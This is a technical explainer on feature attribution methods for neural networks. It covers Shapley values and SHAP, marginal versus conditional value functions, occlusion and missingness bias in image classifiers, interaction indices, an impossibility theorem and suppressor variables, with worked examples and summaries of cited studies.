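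*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2021) lists four properties that only this formula satisfies together. Three are the completeness (here called efficiency), linearity and dummy properties of Integrated Gradients, with v in place of the network f. The fourth, symmetry, means that two regions get the same value if they add the same amount to every set.

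In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed that Shapley values, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation all explain a prediction with an additive model of present and absent features. They united these methods under the name SHAP. Among such models, only the Shapley values match the prediction exactly, assign zero to absent features and are consistent. Consistency means that if the network changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, its attribution can't fall.

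These guarantees all concern v, and none of them settles how to compute v(S) for a network that needs a complete image.

The exact formula requires every possible set of regions. Ten regions have 1,024 sets, but the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer have about 10⁵⁹. One shortcut is to draw random orderings, add the regions one at a time, and average what each region contributes. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead runs LIME's regression with the weights

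π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)],

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete image, which forces the fit to be exact there and corrects the 1.25 in the headlight example. In practice, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the sets. Even so, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, found that it needed more than 100,000 runs of a vision transformer to converge.

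### Choosing a distribution for what is absent

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the choice of replacement as a single formula. Let x_S be the features that stay and X_rest the features to replace. Then

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with X_rest drawn from a distribution q.

Three choices of q are common:

- Baseline: q always returns the same values, such as gray.
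- Marginal: q = p(x_rest), the distribution of those features across the dataset.
- Conditional: q = p(x_rest | x_S), their distribution among inputs that share the visible values.

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values differ in how they combine the resulting scores, and each can use any of the three. Sarpong and Commey write that in Shapley-based attribution, the definition of the value function v often matters more than any other modeling choice.

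If the features are statistically independent, p(x_rest | x_S) = p(x_rest), so the marginal and conditional versions give the same v(S) for every set. With dependent features, they can differ even for a linear model. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the case f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ:

marginal: φ₁ = β₁x₁

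conditional: φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

In any additive model, the marginal version gives feature i the value gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)], which depends only on the feature's own term, whatever the correlation between features. The conditional version also transfers credit between correlated features. If β₁ = 0 in the linear model, the model ignores x₁, but the conditional version still gives x₁ the value ρβ₂x₁/2.

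Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent and used the marginal expectation as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued in response that the marginal expectation is itself the right definition.

### A duplicated feature

Their example has two binary features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. Both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The model is f = x₁, and the input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1.

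| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(x₁) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂) | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

The conditional and marginal versions differ only in the third row of scores. If x₂ = 1, x₁ must also be 1, so the conditional expectation is 1. The marginal version draws x₁ independently of x₂ and gets 0.5 on average. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of its contributions when it is added first and when it is added second. This is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 in the conditional version and 0 in the marginal version, where both contributions are zero.

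The conditional scores have an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, although the model is additive. As with the detector that needs only one headlight, knowing either feature is enough. Here the redundancy comes from the data rather than the model, but no one could tell that from the conditional values alone.

### Intervening on the model's inputs

Janzing and colleagues base their case on the difference between observing and intervening. Observing that x₂ = 1 tells us something about x₁. Setting the model's second input to 1 tells us nothing about x₁, because an input to a program does not change the other inputs. In the notation of causal inference, where do(…) means setting a variable by hand,

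E[f | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal version. It breaks the dependence between the visible and the missing features but keeps the dependence among the missing ones. The argument requires no knowledge of what causes what in the outside world, since the only causal relation it uses is that a program's inputs determine its output. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

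Aas and colleagues developed such estimates because the marginal version runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as (0, 1) in the duplicated-feature example. Rozenfeld, who favors the marginal version, gives the example of someone under 16 with a driver's license. A model's output on such inputs may be arbitrary because training did not constrain it.

In the same example, the models x₁, x₂ and x₁·x₂ give identical outputs on every input that can occur, but at (1, 1) their marginal Shapley values are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). The conditional Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25) for all three models, because they are computed using only inputs that can occur.

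Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, showed that the choice between marginal and conditional importance matters for audits. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while its conditional importance stayed about the same. Both results are correct, because the fine-tuned network no longer used the entry for sex but could reproduce nearly the same decisions from other features. The marginal result would therefore mislead an auditor who wants to know whether decisions still vary with sex.

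Another experiment used synthetic outliers with 20 features, five of which were inconsistent with the rest. A good explanation should rank those five highest. The marginal version failed to do so in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more, while the conditional version made far fewer errors. The marginal version mixes features from different data points, which breaks the same correlations that an outlier breaks, so it created additional outliers.

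The conditional version has drawbacks too. It requires estimating p(x_rest | x_S) for every set, and the result can be unstable. Lin and colleagues derive upper limits on how fast v(S) can change with the visible features. If the limit for the model itself is L, the limit for the marginal version is also L, but the limit for the conditional version is L + 2BM, where B bounds the size of the output and M bounds how fast the distribution of the missing features changes with the visible ones. M is zero when the features are independent.

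### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. A bank customer refused a loan, for example, wants to know how the bank's model works. The researchers trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features, and set them to their average values in that order. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than the conditional ranking. This is almost true by definition, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the output changes when that feature moves to its average.

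A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene activity measurements. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it assigned importance to genes that the model had left out.

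The dispute continues in 2026. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal version the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) holds that the two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is better in general. He notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for explaining decision trees, default to the marginal version. Users of these releases who don't choose a version therefore get the marginal one, which explains the model.

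### Causal variants

Some researchers want attributions to follow causes in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) applies the do-operation to the real features instead of the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, f = βx₂, and the season x₁ shifts the average temperature by αx₁.

| Version | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
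| Marginal | 0 | βx₂ |
| Conditional | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ |
| Causal, if season affects temperature | ½αβx₁ | βx₂ − ½αβx₁ |
| Causal, if a third factor drives both | 0 | βx₂ |

The conditional version gives the same attributions whatever the causal relation is, but the causal version credits x₁ only if changing x₁ would change x₂. An asymmetric variant, which adds causes before their effects, gives the season the full αβx₁.

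*RelShap* (2026) covers a related case, in which one feature determines a second but can't be recovered from it. In its example, the model is a weighted sum of the two features, and half of the second feature's marginal credit moves to the first.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) uses causal knowledge to deal with suppressor variables, which help a prediction only by explaining away noise in another input. In the paper's example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. A high reading suggests diabetes, but less so after a large breakfast, so conditional Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective. *cc-Shapley* instead treats the other features as set by intervention, which gives carbohydrates a value of zero. This is correct as a claim about the causes of diabetes, but it would misdescribe a good diagnostic model, which does use the breakfast information.

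All of these variants need a causal graph. The pixels of a photograph are correlated because they have a common cause, the objects and light in the scene, and not because they cause each other. By the reasoning of Heskes and colleagues, the causal version for pixels would then be the marginal one, so the problem of impossible inputs would remain.

### Filling in a region of an image

The replacements that researchers use for image regions make very different assumptions about neighboring pixels.

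| Replacement | Assumption about the hidden pixels |
|---|---|
| Gray or black patch | They have one fixed color, whatever surrounds them |
| Same patch from another image | They are typical of photographs but unrelated to their neighbors |
| Blur | Their coarse colors are known, and only the detail is missing |
| Sample given a surrounding ring | They depend only on the nearest pixels |
| Inpainting | They fit everything visible, as judged by a generator |

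In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) compared the second and fourth options. They slid a 10 × 10 pixel window over ImageNet photographs and replaced the pixels inside it ten times at each position. The marginal version took replacements from the same location in other images. The conditional version sampled them from a normal distribution fitted to 14 × 14 pixel patches, given the two-pixel-wide ring around the window. A window's score was the drop in the log odds of the class.

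The conditional maps concentrated more on the object, while the marginal maps also highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbors, for example in a picture of a saxophone. Zintgraf and colleagues count this as an error, but this is the same dispute as the one over duplicated features. A patch gets a high conditional score only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict. The middle of a killer whale's black back is easy to predict, so it would score low even if the classifier relied on it. The comparison also depends on judging the maps by eye.

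The method took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that a normal distribution fitted to small patches leaves out the rest of the scene, which can change what a patch means.

An inpainting network uses the whole visible image to fill in a removed region. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen kept occlusion and LIME unchanged but replaced the gray regions with synthesized content. The results look realistic, but this realism can hide a feature's importance. If we hide one headlight of a car, a good generator will probably paint a new one. The score then stays the same and the headlight is assigned no importance, even if the detector depends on both headlights. A gray patch would reveal that dependence but make the image unnatural.

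*Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) explains a network that classifies radar images. It uses an image generator to convert each image into a short list of latent variables and works with those instead of pixels. This keeps the inputs realistic, but the latent variables, like pixels, are not necessarily independent.

### What gray and black patches do to a classifier

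*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how a ResNet-50's predictions change when patches of 16 × 16 pixels are blacked out. The predictions shifted toward a few classes that resemble the mask, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, they were largely unrelated to the original class. Much of the drop in the correct class's score therefore comes from the black patches themselves rather than from the loss of the information they hide.

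This undermines LIME for such networks. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colors and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colors. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones did. The researchers also hid the top-ranked regions to see how soon the prediction changed, and LIME's choices for ResNet-50 did no better than random ones.

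A vision transformer does not need a fill color, because it accepts a set of patch tokens and can leave some out. The small transformer that Jain and colleagues tested kept its original prediction, or switched to a related class, even when large parts of the image were missing. Its LIME explanations also outperformed random explanations. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) concludes that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias.

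Other evidence suggests that this claim is too strong. Covert and colleagues removed random patches from images given to larger vision transformers and compared the predictions with those for the complete images. With less than 25% of the patches missing, most removal methods changed the predictions little. Beyond that, every method, including the one that ignores tokens, produced predictions that diverged from the original ones unless the network had been trained on incomplete images. According to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), built-in support for missing features can even increase the bias, as it did for a decision-tree model on two medical datasets.

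Dropping a token also removes its part of the image less completely if the model has already mixed information between tokens. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) computes Shapley values for a model that answers questions about images, and hides an image token by blocking attention to it. The paper uses this method instead of black or blurred patches because it excludes the token outright. But, as with LLaVA, the remaining tokens may already carry information about the hidden part.

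### Networks that have learned to handle missing patches

Training on incomplete images solves much of the problem. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions became far more stable.

Covert and colleagues showed that the right kind of training also produces the conditional expectation without any generator. They fine-tuned a copy g of the classifier f to reproduce f's prediction for the complete image while seeing only a random set of patches:

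minimize the average of KL(f(x) ‖ g(x_S)),

where KL measures how far apart two predictions are. Many different images are compatible with the same visible patches, and g can't tell which one it is looking at. Its best strategy is to output the average of f over all of them, which is

g(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Setting the missing patches to zero worked about as well as ignoring their tokens, as long as the network was fine-tuned with the same removal method. The fill value hardly matters once the network has learned to treat those patches as missing.

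To avoid Kernel SHAP's 100,000 runs, they trained another transformer to output the Shapley values of all 196 patches in a single run. Its training loss is the Kernel SHAP regression, averaged over many images, so training doesn't require correct Shapley values. Its estimates were about as accurate as Kernel SHAP's with 120,000 runs.

The next table gives the average probability of the correct class as patches are removed in order of importance, so lower is better. ImageNette contains ten ImageNet classes, and MURA contains X-rays of bones and joints.

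| Method | ImageNette | MURA |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Shapley values | 0.691 | 0.307 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.779 | 0.551 |
| Gradient map | 0.808 | 0.537 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 0.917 | 0.694 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.930 | 0.796 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 |

Removing one patch at a time did little better than chance on ImageNette, where objects are large and the remaining patches still give plenty of evidence of them. The comparison favors the Shapley values because the test removes patches in the same way and uses the same fine-tuned network. They still came first when the test used a separately trained network. When Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier on the reduced images, several other methods did better, probably because the outline of the missing patches revealed the object.

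These values are true to the data in Chen's sense. They describe what the visible patches imply about the classifier's output, so a patch can receive credit because it predicts another patch that the classifier uses. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so g may respond to evidence that f did not use.

*Missingness Bias Calibration* proposes a correction that adjusts a trained classifier and takes less computation than retraining it. The correction reduced missingness bias more than retraining did in several comparisons, though retraining worked better on brain scans.

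### Why larger regions help only partly

Most of these methods score patches or superpixels instead of pixels, mainly to save time. Grouping also weakens the statistical dependence between the features being scored, because neighboring pixels in the same region are kept or removed together. No pixel is replaced with a value that is inconsistent with an unchanged neighbor in its region.

Adjacent blocks of pixels remain correlated, though less so as the blocks get larger. Suppose that neighboring pixels in a row have a correlation of 0.95, and that each further step multiplies the correlation by 0.95. The average colors of two adjacent blocks then have a correlation of 0.60 if each block is 16 pixels long, and 0.26 if each is 50 pixels long. Neighboring pixels on either side of a block boundary still have a correlation of 0.95, which is why a gray patch creates a visible edge.

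Grouping pixels does even less for dependence between distant parts of an image. One headlight makes a second likely, and a fish in a photograph of a catch makes fingers likely. Separate regions remain dependent in this way unless one region contains both parts, and then the method can't score the parts separately. Zintgraf and colleagues found that larger windows at first made their maps smoother and easier to read, but very large ones made them blurry.

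LIME's scores also depend on where the borders between regions fall. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) points out that LIME's regression uses only the list of visible and hidden regions, not the image itself. If the segmentation puts a letterhead and part of the text below it into one region, LIME gives them a single score, however many copies of the image it makes.

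## Features that act jointly

Scoring regions instead of pixels still gives each region a single number. If the network is not additive, that number combines the region's own contribution with a share of every interaction involving it, and a reader can't separate the two from the heatmap.

### Equal scores for different detectors

The two-headlight detectors are the simplest example of features that act jointly. Headlight A's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to the detector's output when it comes first and when it comes second.

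| Scoring rule | A added first | A added second | Shapley value of A | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point per headlight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One point if either is visible | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| One point only if both are visible | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

Headlight B gets the same values. The average hides the difference between the two orders, which is the interaction.

The Shapley interaction index extends this to more than two features. It averages the interaction between i and j over all contexts, meaning all sets S of other visible features:

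Iᵢⱼ = sum over all sets S without i and j of [|S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (M − 1)!] · (v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)).

A positive index means that, on average, each feature contributes more when the other is present, and a negative index means it contributes less. For two headlights, the only possible S is the empty set, so the index is 0, −1 or +1, as in the table.

Suppose a detector outputs 1 if the radiator grille or both headlights are visible, and 0 otherwise. The interaction between the headlights is +1 when the grille is hidden and 0 when it is visible, and these average to an interaction index of +0.5. Each headlight has an index of −0.5 with the grille, because the grille makes the headlight unnecessary. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the grille and 1/6 for each headlight. They show that the grille matters more, but not that it can replace the headlights.

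### Three interaction indices

Interactions can also cancel across contexts. If a detector needs any two of three parts, the interaction between two parts is +1 when the third is hidden and −1 when it is visible. Their index is therefore zero, even though the detector is far from additive. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) use this majority rule to argue against the older index. They also object that its values for single features and pairs do not add up to the prediction.

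Completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy property leave only one possible score for single features, the Shapley value, but they allow many for pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives up completeness and adds the rule that the index of A and B must equal A's Shapley value with B always present minus A's Shapley value with B always absent. *n*-Shapley values, which *SHAP-IQ* (2023) describes, restore completeness. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps completeness. When it scores single features and pairs, each single feature gets only what it contributes to an empty image, and the pairs share the rest.

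Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the regression behind Kernel SHAP instead. They keep its weights but add a term for every pair, so the scores are the coefficients of the best-fitting model with pairwise interactions. The formulas give these values for two detectors with three parts each:

| | All three parts needed | Any two parts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of a part | 1/3 | 1/3 |
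| Shapley interaction index of a pair | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley–Taylor | part 0, pair 1/3 | part 0, pair 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | part −1/6, pair 1/2 | part 1/3, pair 0 |

Shapley–Taylor gives both detectors the same scores. Faith-Shap distinguishes them, but it also gives every pair a zero under the "any two" rule, because the best pairwise fit to that rule is additive. A zero for every pair on either index other than Shapley–Taylor therefore doesn't show that a model is additive.

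Tsai and colleagues give a starker example against Shapley–Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.2, so the full group earns 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley–Taylor assigns zero to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap assigns 0.95 to each person and −0.19 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to construct the payoff.

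Measuring higher-order interactions quickly takes much more computation. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and about 1.2 million triples. Measuring an interaction in one context takes four runs of the network for a pair and eight for a triple, and an exact index requires measuring it in every context. Researchers therefore mostly measure only pairs and sample the contexts.

### Substituting and switching off

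A negative interaction can mean that two features substitute for each other or that one cancels the other's effect. Under the "either" rule, the headlights substitute for each other and the interaction is −1. Now take a detector that gives one point for a headlight unless it also detects a price tag, which reveals that the car is a toy. The headlight alone scores 1, and the tag alone, both together and neither all score 0. The interaction is again 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, this time because the tag cancels the headlight's point.

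*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives a version in which the two cases are even harder to tell apart. In terms of headlights, suppose we replace a hidden headlight with one from a random photograph. Each headlight works in half of such photographs, independently of the other. One detector needs at least one working headlight, and both work in the photograph being explained. The other detector needs both to work, and headlight B is broken.

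| | "Either" rule, both working | "Both" rule, B broken |
|---|---|---|
| v(A,B) | 1 | 0 |
| v(A) | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(B) | 1 | 0 |
| v(neither) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of A alone, v(A) − v(neither) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of A in context, v(A,B) − v(B) | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the rest, v(B) − v(neither) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

They differ only in the last row. A loses its effect in both photographs, but the rest of the image supplies what A would have added only under the "either" rule. Oh uses this difference to classify features whose effect shrinks in context. Such a feature is "redundant" if the remaining features reproduce at least half of the loss, and "gated", meaning switched off, if they do not. Four other labels cover features that are inactive, act alone, gain from the context or reverse direction in it.

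On models fitted to artificial data with known logic, the rule correctly identified 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated cases. A rule that used only the size and sign of Shapley-type interaction values identified no cases of either kind. Those values do contain the necessary information, however. When Oh applied the same labels to them and added up the scores of all the other features, accuracy was about as high as with his own method.

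His datasets are all tables, and applying the method to images would not be straightforward. It requires measuring the effect of a feature "alone", which for an image patch means pasting the patch into an unrelated photograph. With 196 patches and 100 background photographs, it would also take almost 59,000 model runs per image.

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, propose a score for substitution in models that combine two kinds of input, such as a film poster and a plot summary. For features u and v in a context S, let g_u, g_v and g_uv be the gains from adding u, v or both, and let g_max be the larger of g_u and g_v. The score is

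R = mean of max(0, min(g_uv, g_max)) / (1 + mean of |g_uv − g_max|),

where the means run over sampled contexts. Two headlights under the "either" rule have gains of 1, 1 and 1, so R = 1. The headlight and the price tag have gains of 1, 0 and 0, so R = 0.

However, the formula uses only the larger of the two single gains. If a headlight is paired with an irrelevant patch of sky, the gain is 1 for the headlight, 0 for the sky and 1 for both together, which also gives R = 1. The researchers reduce this problem by considering only features that an attribution method ranks highly, but a high R still doesn't show that each feature is sufficient on its own. Their finding that hiding high-scoring pairs hurts performance more than hiding random pairs doesn't show this either, since the same thing would happen if only one feature in each pair mattered.

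Redundancy may also lie in the data rather than the model. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (Shamail and McWhite, 2025) adds features in random order and records how much each one reduces the prediction error. Its L-score runs from −1, where two features help only together, to +1, where only the first one added helps. In artificial data where one input was a noisy cube of another, the L-score detected the redundancy and SHAP interaction values did not. SHAP explains the model rather than the data, and a model that uses only one of two correlated inputs has no interaction between them. The L-score has no separate value for switching off.

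### Interactions between patches and words

A model that answers questions about images has to combine words with image content, so interactions between the two are of particular interest. In *MultiSHAP*, Wang and Wang (2025) estimated the Shapley interaction index between each image patch and each word. They studied the question-answering model ViLT, a related model that diagnoses rare diseases from faces, and CLIP, which matched images to captions. Each image had 49 patches. They hid patches by setting them to zero and words by replacing them with a mask token. Sampling 128 contexts per example took 70 seconds on a laptop.

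An example's synergy ratio is the sum of its positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all its interactions. In four datasets, with 500 examples from each, the average ratio ranged from 0.515 to 0.558. These values are hard to interpret because estimates that were pure noise around zero would give 0.5. Differences between groups are more informative. Among patients with three genetic syndromes, the ratio was 0.61 for the syndrome with the most distinctive face, 0.59 for the next and 0.54 for the least distinctive, although three groups are too few to establish a trend.

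The ratio does not indicate whether an answer is right. It was 0.62 for one wrong answer, where the question about a bottle top interacted strongly with colorful objects elsewhere in a refrigerator. It was 0.41 when ViLT correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?". The word "white" had negative interactions with the white dog, which Wang and Wang interpret as the model filtering out evidence for "yes". That may be true, but substitution could also produce a negative index, and the zeroed patches may have effects of their own, as black patches do in ResNet-50.

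### Regions that help alone and hurt in context

A feature's contribution can change sign as more of the image becomes visible. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image lowers the class score. They created one by putting a red marker on every dog photograph, 30% of cat photographs and no bird photographs in a training set. In the cat photographs they selected for study, the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible, presumably because it ruled out birds. Once most of the cat was visible, the marker lowered the score.

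Shapley values average over both situations, so the marker can get a positive score. The researchers propose the least core, another way of dividing a total from the theory of cooperative games. It looks for scores xᵢ that add up to the complete image's score v(N) and satisfy

sum of xᵢ over S ≥ v(S) − ε, for every set S,

with ε as small as possible. No group of regions may then get much less than it would score alone. Applying the condition to everything except D gives an upper limit on D's score:

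x_D ≤ v(N) − v(everything except D) + ε.

The difference on the right is negative for a distractor, so a large positive score is possible only if ε is large.

The natural distractors came from photographs in Salient ImageNet, where people had judged which image features belong to the main object. Each image was divided into 49 patches, and regions were kept if their contribution was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones. The controls were other regions that affected the prediction without this reversal. The table gives average total scores for each region.

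| Network and region | Shapley | Least core | Shapley is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors (354) | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, controls (200) | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, distractors (108) | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, controls (200) | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

In one photograph, adding the fire to a mostly visible stove lowered the class score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60, and its least-core score was 0.85.

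The least core thus gives distractors less credit, but the credit is still positive on average, so a user could not tell from its sign that they do harm. Plain occlusion takes only two runs and would reveal the harm, because it gives every distractor a negative score by definition. However, it does not show that these regions help in weaker contexts.

The experiment also tests the theory less strictly than it seems to. The least core has a constraint for every set of patches, which is far too many to compute, so Nagarajan and colleagues sampled sets that contain each patch with a probability of one half. These samples almost never include the set "everything except D", whose constraint limits D's score. Several allocations can satisfy the constraints equally well, and they chose the one with the smallest sum of squares. They also note that their results describe the regions they selected,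 not ImageNet in general.

### An impossibility theorem

Richer scores would not solve every problem, because some questions about a model can't be answered from its attribution scores even when no features interact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value, for example whether it rises or falls, or whether it changes at all. The user must choose between two such behaviors using only the attribution scores.

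The theorem applies to methods with two properties, which both Integrated Gradients and SHAP have. One is completeness. The other, which the researchers call linearity, is that in an additive model each feature gets the score its own term would get alone. The theorem also assumes that

- the baseline puts some weight on values of feature j outside the range the user asks about, as a black image usually does;
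- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior near the image with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere, as ReLU networks can.

Under these assumptions, for every rule that turns scores into a decision,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of recognizing one behavior, and specificity is the worst-case probability of recognizing the other. No rule can guarantee a better combination of the two than a coin flip.

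For example, suppose a single pixel has a brightness of 0.5, the baseline is 0, and two detectors respond to it as follows.

| Brightness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Detector 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Completeness requires the pixel's attribution to be f(0.5) − f(0) = 0.5 for both detectors. But slightly brightening the pixel raises detector 1's output and lowers detector 2's. The general proof similarly fixes the function's behavior near the image, then changes the function farther away to produce any chosen score. The score can therefore be zero when the local effect is strong, or large when there is no local effect. Interaction indices can't help, because each detector depends on only one pixel, so all its interactions are zero.

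This result describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test is hard because it concerns single pixels, while the SHAP software they used for images hides groups of pixels at a time.

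The scores can still be a correct division of f(x) − f(baseline), but the theorem rules out using them to predict the model's behavior near the image unless more is known about the model. If the model is linear, for example, the scores determine its behavior exactly. For small enough changes, the plain gradient is reliable, even though it fails under saturation.

The user can also query the model directly. Suppose that the output never changes faster than L times the feature. Trying n random values within the range then detects a change of at least ε with probability

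1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never raises a false alarm. For L = 1, a range of δ = 0.05 and a change of ε = 0.01, five runs already give a probability of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for a probability above 90%. A narrower question is much cheaper. To find out what happens when one particular gray patch covers the watermark, a user needs to run the network only once more.

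## Whether attribution scores track what a model has learned

A feature can receive a high attribution score even if it carries no information about the target, and this can happen even in a linear model with two inputs. People often overlook this when they read an attribution map as a record of what a network learned in training. If the map highlights a watermark, for example, they conclude that the watermark was more common in one class and that the network uses it as a shortcut. But the watermark could receive a high score even if it was equally common in every class.

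### Suppressor variables

Suppose that a signal z is either −1 or 1, and a model has to recover it from two measurements. The first contains the signal plus noise, and the second contains only the noise:

x₁ = z + noise and x₂ = noise.

The best linear model gives the inputs weights of 1 and −1, because x₁ − x₂ = z. The second input is a suppressor variable, since it is independent of the target but cancels the noise in the first. The table gives several measures of importance when the noise is normally distributed with variance 1.

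| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best classifier that has only this input | 84% | 50% |
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Increase in squared error when the input is set to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Increase in squared error when the input is shuffled | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

Only the first and last rows show that x₂ is uninformative. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a more general version in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, permutation importance and both marginal and conditional SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero score. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input, but this comparison depends on units. If the second instrument recorded the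 noise at half the size, the weight on x₂ would double to −2 and its contribution to the output would stay the same.

The covariance in the last row is also an attribution method, called the linear activation pattern. It gives x₂ a score of zero because it uses the data as well as the model. In Doumanoglou and colleagues' terms, the weights form a decoding direction and the covariances point along an encoding direction. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the scores of suppressors in nonlinear models.

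### The dispute over uninformative features

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a method should rate a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Otherwise, they argue, a doctor may reject a good model because it gives weight to something unrelated to the disease, and a scientist may mistake the same feature for a discovery. In one of their examples, blood pressure is related to a disease and age is not, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model needs the patient's age to interpret the blood pressure. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using it to predict performance, or to remove the influence of sex from another input. The score is the same in both cases, but only the first use would be a reason to call the model biased.

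Haufe and colleagues question whether the model in the example "uses" x₂, since its output is statistically independent of x₂. If the noise in the world changed, both measurements would change together and the output would stay the same, but changing only the x₂ value fed to the program would change the output. Janzing and colleagues based their case for marginal SHAP on this distinction between intervening on the world and intervening on a program's inputs.

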